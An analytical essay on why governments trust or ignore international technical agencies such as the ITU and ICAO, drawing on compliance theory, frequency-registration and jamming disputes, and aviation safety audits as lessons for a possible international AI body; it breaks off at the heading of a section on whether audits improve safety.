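# Why Some International Technical Agencies Are Trusted and Others Ignored, and What an AI Agency Could Copy

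## What do these agencies do, and what would it mean to trust one?

Governments use international technical agencies to handle problems that cross borders and need specialist knowledge, such as allocating radio frequencies, keeping aircraft safe, tracking epidemics and accounting for nuclear material. The agencies have no police and no power to tax. Governments follow some of them almost automatically, believe others but don't act on what they say, and overrule others when the stakes rise.

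Since 2023, governments and companies have been looking for a model for an international body on artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This gives them a new reason to understand why some agencies are trusted and others ignored. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies by invited outside experts on aviation, nuclear, climate and other bodies. In the foreword, two Microsoft executives conclude that choosing which agency to imitate matters less than choosing the functions, such as setting standards or building scientific consensus. That is sensible as far as it goes, but a new body can copy an old one's functions and still be ignored.

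Six bodies cover most of the range, from rule-making to inspection.

| Body | Founded | What it produces | Whom it addresses | What it may do to a government that disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 1865, as the International Telegraph Union | Binding rules on radio frequencies and satellite orbits; voluntary technical standards | Governments, which license broadcasters and operators | Refuse or cancel the register entry that protects a station against interference |
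| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 1944 by treaty; at work from 1947 | Safety standards, with a right to opt out; audit findings | Governments, which regulate airlines and airports | Publish serious safety failings; suspend voting rights in a few narrow cases |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 1948 | Health regulations, which bind; emergency advice and guidelines, which do not | Governments and their health ministries | Ask for an explanation; suspend voting rights, in practice over unpaid fees |
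| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | Assessments of the published science | Governments, as makers of climate policy | Nothing |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 1997 | Inspection findings | Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Suspend rights; recommend joint measures; refer the case to the United Nations |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | Inspection findings; advisory safety standards | Governments with nuclear material or plants | Withdraw assistance; report the case to the UN Security Council |

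None of the six can fine a government. The strongest step the IAEA and the OPCW can take is to refer a case to the United Nations, where other governments decide whether to act. When governments, markets or firms outside an agency impose penalties based on its findings, this is called third-party enforcement. Some rules hardly need a penalty. A rule is self-enforcing if each government gains by following it as long as the others do. A frequency plan comes close, because a country that broadcasts on its neighbour's frequency usually spoils its own reception too.

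### Who runs them

Member states, the governments that have joined an agency or its treaty, direct all six bodies. They set the budget, adopt the rules and choose the leadership, while the permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepares and carries out their decisions. Under the statute of the IAEA (2026), a General Conference of all members meets every year. A smaller Board of Governors directs much of the agency's work between those meetings. According to the American broadcaster ABC17 News, the IAEA has 181 members and about 2,500 employees, and its Board consists of 35 countries and meets five times a year.

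Governments care a lot about who sits on that Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the quarrel over its seats back to before the agency existed. The Board has grown from 23 members to 35, but as of September 2026 twelve of the agency's member states could not sit on it because they belonged to none of the regional groups by which the statute allocates seats.

Member states have the last word at the WHO, as the dispute over Argentina's withdrawal shows. Argentina gave notice in March 2025 that it was leaving, although the WHO's constitution contains no exit clause. In January 2026 the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, advised the executive board in writing not to accept the notice as effective. According to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026), the board, made up of member states' representatives, set the advice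 aside in February and adopted a draft that Argentina had proposed. In May the World Health Assembly, where all members sit, agreed by consensus on a compromise that "noted" the withdrawal, as AFP's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026) reported.

Governments also control these agencies' funding. An assessed contribution is the membership fee that a government owes an agency under an agreed scale. An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment that the donor ties to a particular use, which gives the donor a say in the agency's work. Losing one large funder can badly damage an agency. After United States money stopped, the WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, between January and June 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026).

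### Four things that "trusted" can mean

People who call an agency trusted may mean any of four things. The first is credibility, the degree to which people believe the agency's factual statements, for instance that a disease has reached a given province. The second is legitimacy, the belief that the agency has the right to make a decision and made it fairly. The third is compliance, meaning that governments act in line with the agency's rules or recommendations, whatever their motive. The fourth is policy autonomy, the agency's ability to choose problems and remedies without interference from governments. Political scientists distinguish autonomy on paper (de jure) from autonomy in practice (de facto).

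An agency can easily have some of these kinds of trust without the others. A health minister could believe every figure in a WHO bulletin but think the WHO has no business commenting on the country's borders, close those borders against its advice, and then vote to raise its budget.

An agency has expert authority when people defer to its advice without re-checking it because they see the agency as an expert. This deference lies somewhere between belief and obedience. A small aviation regulator that lacks the engineers and money to test an ICAO standard defers in this way when it copies the standard into national law. Much of a technical agency's practical value comes from this deference, since re-checking is expensive.

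The IPCC is the clearest case of an agency that is trusted for its findings but not with control of its own timetable. Its reports are the standard statement of climate science, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes them as influential. It also records that in October 2026 governments failed, for the sixth time running, to agree when the next set should appear. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the impasse had by then lasted nearly three years and could leave countries to plan the next phase of climate action without an agreed view of, among other things, how far some warming can be reversed. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that members agreed a 2027 budget on 4 December, after another long deadlock, but had still not settled the timetable.

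The two can also conflict. Governments join these bodies partly because they will direct them, and then criticise them for taking that direction. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the official announcement that the United States had completed its departure in January 2026, gave as one reason the WHO's failure to show independence from the political influence of its member states. A government explaining its own exit is not a reliable source on how the WHO behaves, but the complaint identifies a real problem with how such bodies are set up.

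Opinion surveys mostly measure legitimacy. Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Global Governance*, found that average public confidence in international organisations is slightly higher than confidence in national governments, and that political and social leaders think better of these organisations than the general public does. So trust in them has not collapsed across the board. But these figures are little help in predicting whether a cabinet under pressure will follow a particular piece of advice.

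### Why a high compliance rate proves little

Ranking agencies by compliance is difficult because compliance is hard to count, even though it looks like the easiest of the four to measure. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time, and others have repeated the line ever since. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) pointed out that nobody seemed to have offered evidence for it, and that it is hard to imagine what the evidence would be. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia every day for years, and there is no obvious way to decide how many acts of compliance that is.

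They therefore took as a working assumption that states tend to comply, and asked why breaches occur. They argued that few breaches are deliberate. Treaty language is often unclear, sometimes because the negotiators could agree only on words that each side could read its own way. Many governments lack the means to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries without the expertise to gather the data. Large social or economic changes also take time, so a treaty judged early looks less effective than it is. If this is right, clearer rules, technical help and openness should improve compliance, and punishment will mostly not help.

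Three years later, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered them in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had had little to do with it, but denied that much follows. They offer the analogy of a school board member who cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent, hears no more wrong notes at fifteen concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

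What one needs to know, then, is how difficult the music was. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation: the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth matters because it raises the temptation to cheat. Suppose that two countries agree to lower their tariffs, and that each would gain *g* by cheating for one period while the other keeps its word. The victim then responds by going back to high tariffs for *n* periods, which costs the cheat *l* in each. With a discount factor δ, which makes a loss next year count for a little less than a loss today, the threat deters only if

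*g* ≤ *l* (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

As the agreed cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so *n* has to rise. In their worked example, both tariffs start at 100 per cent and δ is 0.95. A 5 per cent reduction needs a threatened punishment of only two periods, but even a threat to abandon the treaty for ever cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on preferences that the modellers assumed, but the main result is that deeper promises need heavier penalties.

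The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues mostly fits their thesis. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood, and its successor allowed total warheads to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the Montreal Protocol, most of the cuts in emissions came before the treaty was ratified. But the arms agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, which is reasonable but also makes their thesis harder to refute.

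Critics of the managerial view have a better answer on the causes of breaches. In the 1920s and 1930s Japan and Italy built cruisers a fifth larger than they had announced under the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit. Vague wording or a lack of technical help can't explain those breaches. Oil tankers are the most telling case, because the managerial side had cited them as evidence for its own view. From 1954 to 1978 international limits on dumping oil at sea had little effect. A new treaty then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which removed the main reason for dumping. Almost all owners complied, although the tanks were costly and took up cargo space. Ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. The tanks were simple to inspect, so transparency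 improved too, but it was backed by a penalty that port authorities imposed, not the international body that wrote the rule.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Chayes and Chayes said that governments will settle for a looser treaty when they doubt that a strict one would hold, but they saw this as a beginning. The ozone agreements started in 1985 with a convention that contained no substantive obligations, moved to a 50 per cent cut two years later, and by 1990 aimed at a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues doubt that such steps can go on for long unless enforcement grows too. The dispute is about whether shallow agreements deepen by themselves, and compliance rates cannot settle it because they may be equally high either way.

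Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes more sharply between compliance with a rule and its effectiveness, the degree to which it changes behaviour in the way its makers wanted. For most of their history the whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect even as whale numbers crashed. States of the former Soviet Union met many environmental targets in the 1990s simply because their factories had closed. Conversely, a demanding rule that many governments only partly follow may change behaviour more than an easy one that all of them follow fully.

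Evidence also emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, which makes the whaling record less reliable. A declaration is a government's formal report of what it holds or does. Verification is the agency's check, using its own information, that the declaration is true and complete. Without verification, a compliance rate may measure little more than how well governments fill in forms.

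### What might explain the difference

So the informative cases are those in which an agency asked a government to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. Scholars disagree about what determines whether governments comply in such cases. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, writes that realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, had dominated the field since the Second World War, and that newer work gives law and institutions a larger role.

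On the realist view, the agency itself contributes little. Governments follow self-enforcing rules because doing so is in their interest, and they should stop complying wherever they would gain by defecting alone. If governments comply because of penalties, compliance should depend on what outsiders are ready to impose. The same agency finding should then influence a government that depends on foreign banks or airlines but not a great power.

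Other explanations attribute more of the trust to the agency itself. If the power to inspect matters, governments should accept findings from an agency's own samples and instruments more readily than findings based on what governments choose to report. Expert staff might matter because outsiders would rather rely on their judgement than redo the work. Independent funding might matter because a secretariat that depends on earmarked donations has reason to please the donors. Fair procedure might matter because a government that took part in a decision finds it awkward to reject it later, although the same procedure gives every participant a chance to stall, as the IPCC's members have done since early 2024.

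## Why do countries follow ITU's radio rules when nobody can force them to?

Self-interest explains more about why governments comply in radio than in any other field. A receiver picks up any signal that reaches its antenna on the frequency it is tuned to. If two transmitters of similar strength share that frequency, the receiver cannot separate them, and both audiences hear noise. Satellites extend this problem across whole continents. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so it appears fixed in the sky. A dish pointed at it also collects signals from satellites a degree or two to either side, so good positions are scarce.

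The rules against interference are in the Radio Regulations, which have treaty status (Matas 2020, *WRC-19 Outcome and Challenges*). Governments revise them every few years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. The Radiocommunication Bureau, part of the ITU's secretariat, applies them day to day. Hard cases go to the Radio Regulations Board (RRB), which the ITU describes as a panel of twelve elected experts.

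### From filing to protection

A satellite company must apply to the ITU for frequencies through its government. Oman, for example, filed for a network called OMANSAT-73.5E, named after its orbital position at 73.5 degrees East. The filing gives the network's position, frequencies, power and coverage, and the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau publishes it for every government to see. Later filers have to work around earlier ones, so the date the Bureau receives a filing determines the network's priority.

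Oman next has to seek agreement with each government whose earlier network its signals might disturb, a step called coordination. Engineers on the two sides exchange calculations and bargain over power levels, where the beams point, or how to divide the frequencies. This can take years, and in July 2026 Oman was still completing its agreements.

The government then notifies the Bureau of the network's final characteristics. The Bureau checks that they fit the international table that allocates each band to particular uses, and that the required agreements exist. If so, it enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register. A government that could not reach agreement with an earlier filer can often have its frequencies entered anyway, but it must stop any interference its network causes to the earlier one.

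The entry lapses unless a satellite uses it. An operator normally has seven years from filing to bring the frequencies into use, which means keeping a working satellite at the stated position for 90 days without a break. The Board applies this rule strictly. Cyprus held a satellite at 89.5 degrees East for about 49 days in 2024 before the satellite drifted out of place during heavy solar activity. According to the ITU's summary of the Board's November 2025 meeting, the Board refused to make an exception because operators should expect such conditions. Oman, whose deadline was 13 December 2025, had hired an interim satellite to hold its place, but the launch was delayed and it asked for an extension until April 2027. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB* (2026) shows that the Board did not yet grant the extension, but kept the entry until its October meeting and asked Oman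 to explain why it had relied on an unproven vehicle to carry the satellite to its orbit.

Oman stands to gain international recognition. Other governments must take a registered frequency into account when they assign their own, and its holder can complain to the Bureau and the Board about interference. Unregistered stations don't have these rights. When the Dominican Republic reported trouble on the FM band along its border with Haiti, the Board suggested that it register its stations first.

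### When a rule enforces itself

Nobody in this procedure can force a government to do anything, but this example shows why that often doesn't matter. Two neighbouring countries, A and B, each want to start a radio service. Two frequencies are available, and the lower one carries further. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's benefit and the second is B's.

| | B uses the low frequency | B uses the high frequency |
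|---|---|---|
| A uses the low frequency | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A uses the high frequency | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two agree that A will use the low frequency and B the high one. If B then moves to the low frequency, the signals collide and B's benefit falls from 2 to 0. If A moves to the high one, it loses 3 for the same reason. Both therefore have a reason to keep the agreement even if nobody monitors or threatens them.

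But B would rather have the other arrangement, in which it gets 3. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this point about the ITU in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that governments agreed the spectrum needed rules but fought over which ones, and that their relative power decided the outcome. The queue for satellite positions, for example, favours countries that can build satellites early, and poorer countries campaigned in the 1970s and 1980s for positions reserved in advance. They partly succeeded, and some bands now have plans that give each country an allotment whether or not it has a satellite. The ITU's summary of the Board's June 2024 meeting records that nine more governments had just received national allotments in one of these plans.

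The problem is different if countries A and B have FM stations near their common border and agree to keep the signals weak so that neither drowns out the other.

| | B keeps to the agreed power | B raises its power |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the agreed power | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A raises its power | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by cheating whether B keeps its word (4 instead of 3) or cheats (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3. The agreement now needs a penalty. In Downs and colleagues' formula, a cheat gains 1 and then loses 1 in each period of retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cheat loses 0.95 from one period of retaliation, slightly less than the gain, and about 1.85 from two, which is enough to deter cheating. The threat works only if the neighbour has transmitters strong enough to carry it out.

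Italy is close to this case. Its neighbours have complained for years that Italian FM stations drown out theirs, contrary to a frequency plan agreed in Geneva in 1984. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed by the lack of progress and told Italy that its difficulties came from its own decision not to apply the plan. Italy was meanwhile putting digital radio stations on frequencies it had not coordinated. France reported that Italy had suspended talks with it, citing a separate European Commission case against Italy on the matter. An Italian station that ignores the plan still reaches its Italian listeners, while much of the harm is across the border. Italy is a long-standing member and not at war with any of its neighbours, so the simplest explanation for the breach is that Italy benefits from it.

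### Filings without satellites

The queue also gives governments a reason to file for satellites that may never be built, since a filing costs little next to a satellite and obstructs everyone behind it. The ITU's main defence is the deadline for use, which the Board can enforce because it controls entries that governments want. It cancelled a Brazilian network's entry in June 2024 and a Chinese one in July 2026, each time after the government had ignored a request and two reminders to prove that the network was operating. In July 2026 it also refused Australia a two-year extension for a network whose satellite was delayed, because the operator had knowingly chosen a risky new design. Large constellations have staged deadlines, the first of which requires a tenth of the satellites to be in place.

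Operators have met the deadline without adding satellites by moving one spacecraft from position to position, or hiring one temporarily, and registering a network at each stop. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, carried an ITU estimate that 28% of geostationary satellites launched since 2015 had been used to register networks at other positions. These operators comply fully with the rule but defeat much of its purpose, an example of the gap between compliance and effectiveness that Raustiala described.

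### Deliberate interference

A jammer wants the interference, so the payoffs in the first table no longer apply. In June 2024 the Board considered complaints from France, Sweden, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Ukraine about attacks on television satellites. The interference mainly hit channels carrying Ukrainian programmes, sometimes replacing their content. Two satellite operators had traced it to the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. Children's channels were among those interrupted, according to Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024). Russia told France that its own monitoring had found nothing. The Board condemned the interference in the strictest terms and asked Russia to stop any deliberate action immediately.

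Russia hardened its position instead. By July 2025 it was telling regulators that civil satellites supporting Ukraine's military were legitimate targets, according to Space Intel Report. In March 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported that jamming and false signals from Russian territory were disrupting satellite navigation every day and had begun to affect mobile phone networks. According to the ITU's minutes, Russia told Lithuania that the signals protected nuclear power stations and other infrastructure from external threats, and invoked the ITU constitution's exemption for military installations. The Board strongly urged Russia to solve the problem immediately. At the Board's July meeting, Lithuania reported that the interference continued and that Russia had not answered. Yet Russia still uses the complaints procedure itself. At the same meeting, the Board acted on a Russian complaint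 and urged Ukraine to respect the ban on harmful interference.

Two other cases ended better. France traced interference with one of its satellites to Iraq, where someone was relaying signals through the satellite's unused capacity without permission. Iraq did not answer France's reports, but it stopped the transmissions in February 2026, weeks before the Board met to discuss them. The Iraqi government gave up little by ending the piracy. Britain had complained for years about interference with BBC shortwave broadcasts. It traced the interference to China, which said it could not detect it. In July 2026 both governments reported that the disputed frequency was clear. The Board may have helped by keeping them in contact, but since China never accepted that it was the source, nobody can say why the interference ended.

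### Starlink in Iran

The hardest case for the Board concerns satellite internet. A ground station needs a licence from the country it is in. Iran has not licensed Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, but smuggled terminals work there anyway. In March 2023, Iran submitted a complaint to the Board, directed at Norway, which had filed the satellite networks involved, and at the United States.

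ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* reproduces the decisions that followed. Norway and the United States argued that Starlink's terms of service forbade such use and that an operator could not practically check the location of every terminal. The Board pointed out that terminals in Iran displayed a warning in English and Persian, so the system could evidently locate them, and that Starlink had switched off terminals by location in other countries. By November 2025 the Board had noted one operation outside Iran in which Starlink cut off more than 2,500 terminals. Starlink did disable the individual terminals that Iran identified. Norway replied that it would not impose the Board's decisions on its operator without an explicit requirement in the rules. In March 2026 the United States accused the Board of exceeding its mandate. By July the Board had considered the matter at eleven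 consecutive meetings, and neither government had replied to the latest round.

Iran asked the Board to suspend Starlink's frequencies, but the Board answered that it had no authority to do so. It can cancel an unused entry, but no rule allows it to suspend one when the holder's government has broken this obligation. It could only publish the case on a web page and refer it to the next radio conference, in 2027. The Bureau's director told members to keep raising the issue even if this seemed "repetitive or futile".

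A Bureau official explained at the March meeting that such cases are usually easy because an operator loses money and reputation when unauthorised terminals use its service, so it wants them off as much as the complaining government does. That incentive is missing in a country where the operator sells no licensed service. Politics also discouraged compliance. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran claimed that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to organise sabotage during recent protests. The United States pointed out that Iran had shut down its own internet during those protests. Obeying the Board at that time would have cut off people who had few other connections to the outside world.

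The rule's wording is also open to argument, since it requires cooperation "to the maximum extent possible" without saying what that includes. Some governments have proposed spelling this out in 2027. Chayes and Chayes would call this a problem of unclear drafting, but even with a clearer text, the Board would still have no penalty to impose.

### Why the internet was different

In July 2026 the Board declined to consider Iranian complaints about a satellite channel's content and about American and Israeli damage to Iran's telecommunications infrastructure, because it considered both outside its remit. The ITU's members were less restrained in December 2012, when they met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a separate 1988 treaty on telephone and similar traffic between countries. Russia, China and several Arab governments wanted the ITU to have more say over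 the internet. The final text included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the internet's growth. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference, and the United States, Britain and Canada were among those that refused. By contrast, 151 governments signed the results of the 2023 radio conference, according to SatNews (2023).

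The countries that refused to sign in Dubai accepted the ITU's competence on frequencies. But other bodies already coordinated the internet's addresses and technical standards, with companies and engineers taking part alongside governments. Moving that work to the ITU would have given governments the deciding votes, and critics feared that rules on spam and security would become an excuse for censorship. Supporters also had a serious complaint, since the United States government then still had a contractual hold over the management of internet names and addresses. Like the disputes Krasner describes, this one was over which arrangement to have, but countries lost much less by walking out than they would in a frequency dispute. A country that leaves the radio system loses protection for its stations, while internet traffic in the countries that refused to sign kept flowing as before.

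Governments disagreed again at the ITU's four-yearly governing conference in Doha in November 2026. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on the 2012 treaty and others wanted to end its review, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed new negotiations and any wider ITU remit over internet addresses. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had settled these proposals, and only authorised users can read the provisional texts.

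The ITU's general standing is still good. Of its 194 members, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its results. Members re-elected the American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, unopposed with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The United States sponsored her candidacy, though it had left the WHO ten months earlier.

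Governments also agreed that the ITU should promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and good practice, and help developing countries build skills, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). The priorities Gibson lists do not include the power to test, license or inspect AI models.

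## How does ICAO get governments to fix unsafe aviation?

ICAO cannot ground an airline, just as the ITU cannot switch off a transmitter. Unlike the ITU, it also has no rule that nearly enforces itself, because a country that skimps on aircraft inspectors saves money every year, and the crash this makes more likely may never happen. Many governments still fix the problems ICAO's auditors find, mainly because other governments use ICAO's standards and findings to decide which countries' airlines to admit.

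### How a standard is made

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, leaves each government in charge of its own airlines, airports and airspace. The technical rules are in annexes to the treaty, on subjects from pilot licences to the carriage of lithium batteries. A proposal for a new rule goes to the Air Navigation Commission, nineteen specialists whom governments nominate and ICAO's governing Council appoints. One of the Commission's technical panels researches and drafts the rule, which the Council can then adopt by a two-thirds majority. According to *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026), an amendment raised the Council from 36 members to 40 in June 2026, so adoption now takes 27 votes.

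After ICAO's Council votes for a standard, governments have three months to object. Unless a majority of them do, the standard takes effect four months after the vote, so ICAO doesn't have to wait for 193 ratifications. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz's aviation chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* credits much of ICAO's success to a division of labour in which governments choose the aims and approve the result, while industry experts work out the details in a less political setting.

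A government that can't or won't meet a standard may, without anyone's permission, notify ICAO of a "difference", a statement of how its own rules depart from the standard. Another article of the treaty largely closes this loophole. Governments must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the issuing country applied requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A country that declares a lower standard therefore gives every other government a legal reason to turn its aircraft away.

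Regulators that copy their rules from elsewhere can fail to keep them up to date. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that 35% of the countries that had adopted regulations from other sources had no full procedure for updating them when ICAO amended its annexes.

### What the auditors look for

Notified differences are reliable only if governments report them honestly. ICAO began its audit programme in 1999, after accident numbers had risen in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The auditors examine governments, not airlines, using a standard questionnaire that had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and airports.

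Each question also belongs to one of eight "critical elements", which cover the stages of regulation from passing a law to punishing those who break it. The table shows the average percentage of satisfactory answers for each element across the 159 countries ICAO had examined under its current method.

| Critical element | What the government needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | A law that lets inspectors see aircraft, staff and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
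| Detailed regulations | Rules that match ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Aviation authority | A regulator with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Technical staff | Qualified and trained inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | Checks before an airline or a pilot may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
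| Surveillance | Continued inspection of those already approved | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | Action, with penalties if necessary, until the fault is gone | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements rose by 9.6 points on average, and the last three by 3.7. Governments have found it easier to pass laws and train inspectors than to make airlines correct unsafe practices.

The overall score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, skips the questions on manufacturing. ICAO reported a world average of 69% for 2025. Every question counts equally, so a missing training record lowers the score as much as a failure to ground a dangerous airline. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

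Scores vary widely between countries. The lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher report that South Africa's audit gave it a preliminary score of 95.12% in April 2026, the eighth highest in the world. FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026) reports 76.25% for Fiji and 66.6% for the Asia-Pacific region. In 2024, countries in western and central Africa averaged 36% on resolving safety issues, while those in Europe and the North Atlantic averaged 70%. ICAO had still never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen.

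ICAO issues a finding for every unsatisfactory answer, and the government has to submit a corrective action plan. ICAO closes the finding only after checking evidence that the problem has been fixed, sometimes on site. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023. In April 2026 an ICAO team went to Abuja to examine what the government had done since, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported, and the score rose to 91.45%, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*.

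Progress is much slower across the whole programme. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports 2,862 new findings and 985 closed ones in 2025. ICAO carried out 20 activities that year, and seven others were postponed. The official who runs the programme also sees a need to consider time limits for old audit results. Until ICAO sets them, a country can keep displaying a score that reflects the state of its regulator years ago.

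For the worst cases, ICAO has a separate warning called a "significant safety concern". It applies when a government lets an airline or another operator keep using an approval even though the minimum requirements aren't met, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO first alerts the other governments, then publishes the concern if the country doesn't resolve it within a set time. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, the web page where anyone can look up a country's scores, says that such a concern doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is deficient.

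### The penalty comes from outside

ICAO does nothing further to the country, but other governments can restrict its airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assesses for itself whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. It puts those that do in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The European Union bans individual unsafe airlines from its airspace, and it can ban all the airlines that a failing regulator has certified.

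The FAA downgraded Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American passengers, to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. In the meantime, the FAA lent experts to the Mexican regulator. The case therefore lends support to both Downs and colleagues' argument about penalties and Chayes and Chayes's argument about help.

A small calculation shows when such a threat should work. Suppose that a competent regulator costs a government *C* a year more than a weak one. Foreign governments restrict a badly regulated country's airlines with probability *p*, and the restriction costs the country *L* a year. Counting money alone, the government should pay for the better regulator if

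*pL* > *C*.

If fixing its safety problems would cost a country $20 million and foreign restrictions on its flights would cost it $200 million, the fixes break even at a 10% chance of restrictions. If the country has few flights abroad and would lose only $15 million, even the certainty of restrictions won't persuade it. An audit makes restrictions more likely, because it gives foreign governments information they would otherwise have to find for themselves, but it can't increase the country's losses from them. This may be part of the reason audit scores are low in regions with little international traffic, though those regions also have less money for inspectors, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

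Foreign governments need their own reason to act. In aviation they have a good one, since their citizens are on board and keeping a foreign airline out does them little harm. A ban may even please their own airlines, which is a reason to be wary of ratings that one government gives another. Regulators also don't always defer to the strongest among them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, governments grounded the aircraft one by one in March 2019, and the United States, which had certified it, was among the last. ICAO had no power to ground it for everyone. Some proposals for certifying AI follow aviation in making access to markets depend on meeting a common standard.

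### Thailand's ten years in Category 2

Thailand had held the FAA's top safety rating, Category 1, since 1997, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA*. Early in 2015 ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in the way Thailand's regulator certified airlines. Within weeks Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, which hurt low-cost carriers that were expanding there. Thailand missed its deadline to fix the problem, and in June ICAO published the concern by placing a red flag beside the country's name on its website. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods.

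The government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), and made the airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO withdrew the red flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025. According to CAAT, the FAA had reassessed the country in November 2024 and made 36 findings that CAAT then had to correct.

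The FAA's rating also influenced governments and airlines in other countries that had not examined Thailand themselves. *Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*, from Thailand's Public Relations Department, quotes the transport minister as expecting more flights to South Korea and Japan, which take account of the FAA's assessment. Airlines in the Gulf and East Asia had turned down Thai pilots because of the Category 2 rating, according to Thai Examiner.

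But the rating doesn't explain every missing flight. No airline was flying between Thailand and the United States when the FAA restored Category 1, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*. United Airlines returned to Bangkok that October after more than eleven years away (CAAT, 2025), so it had left before ICAO's warning, and a Category 2 rating doesn't stop American airlines from flying to the country concerned. Thai Airways had dropped its unprofitable Los Angeles route a few weeks before the downgrade. The restrictions in Asia did more immediate damage, and Thailand's reforms began while those were in force.

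### Do the audits make flying safer?

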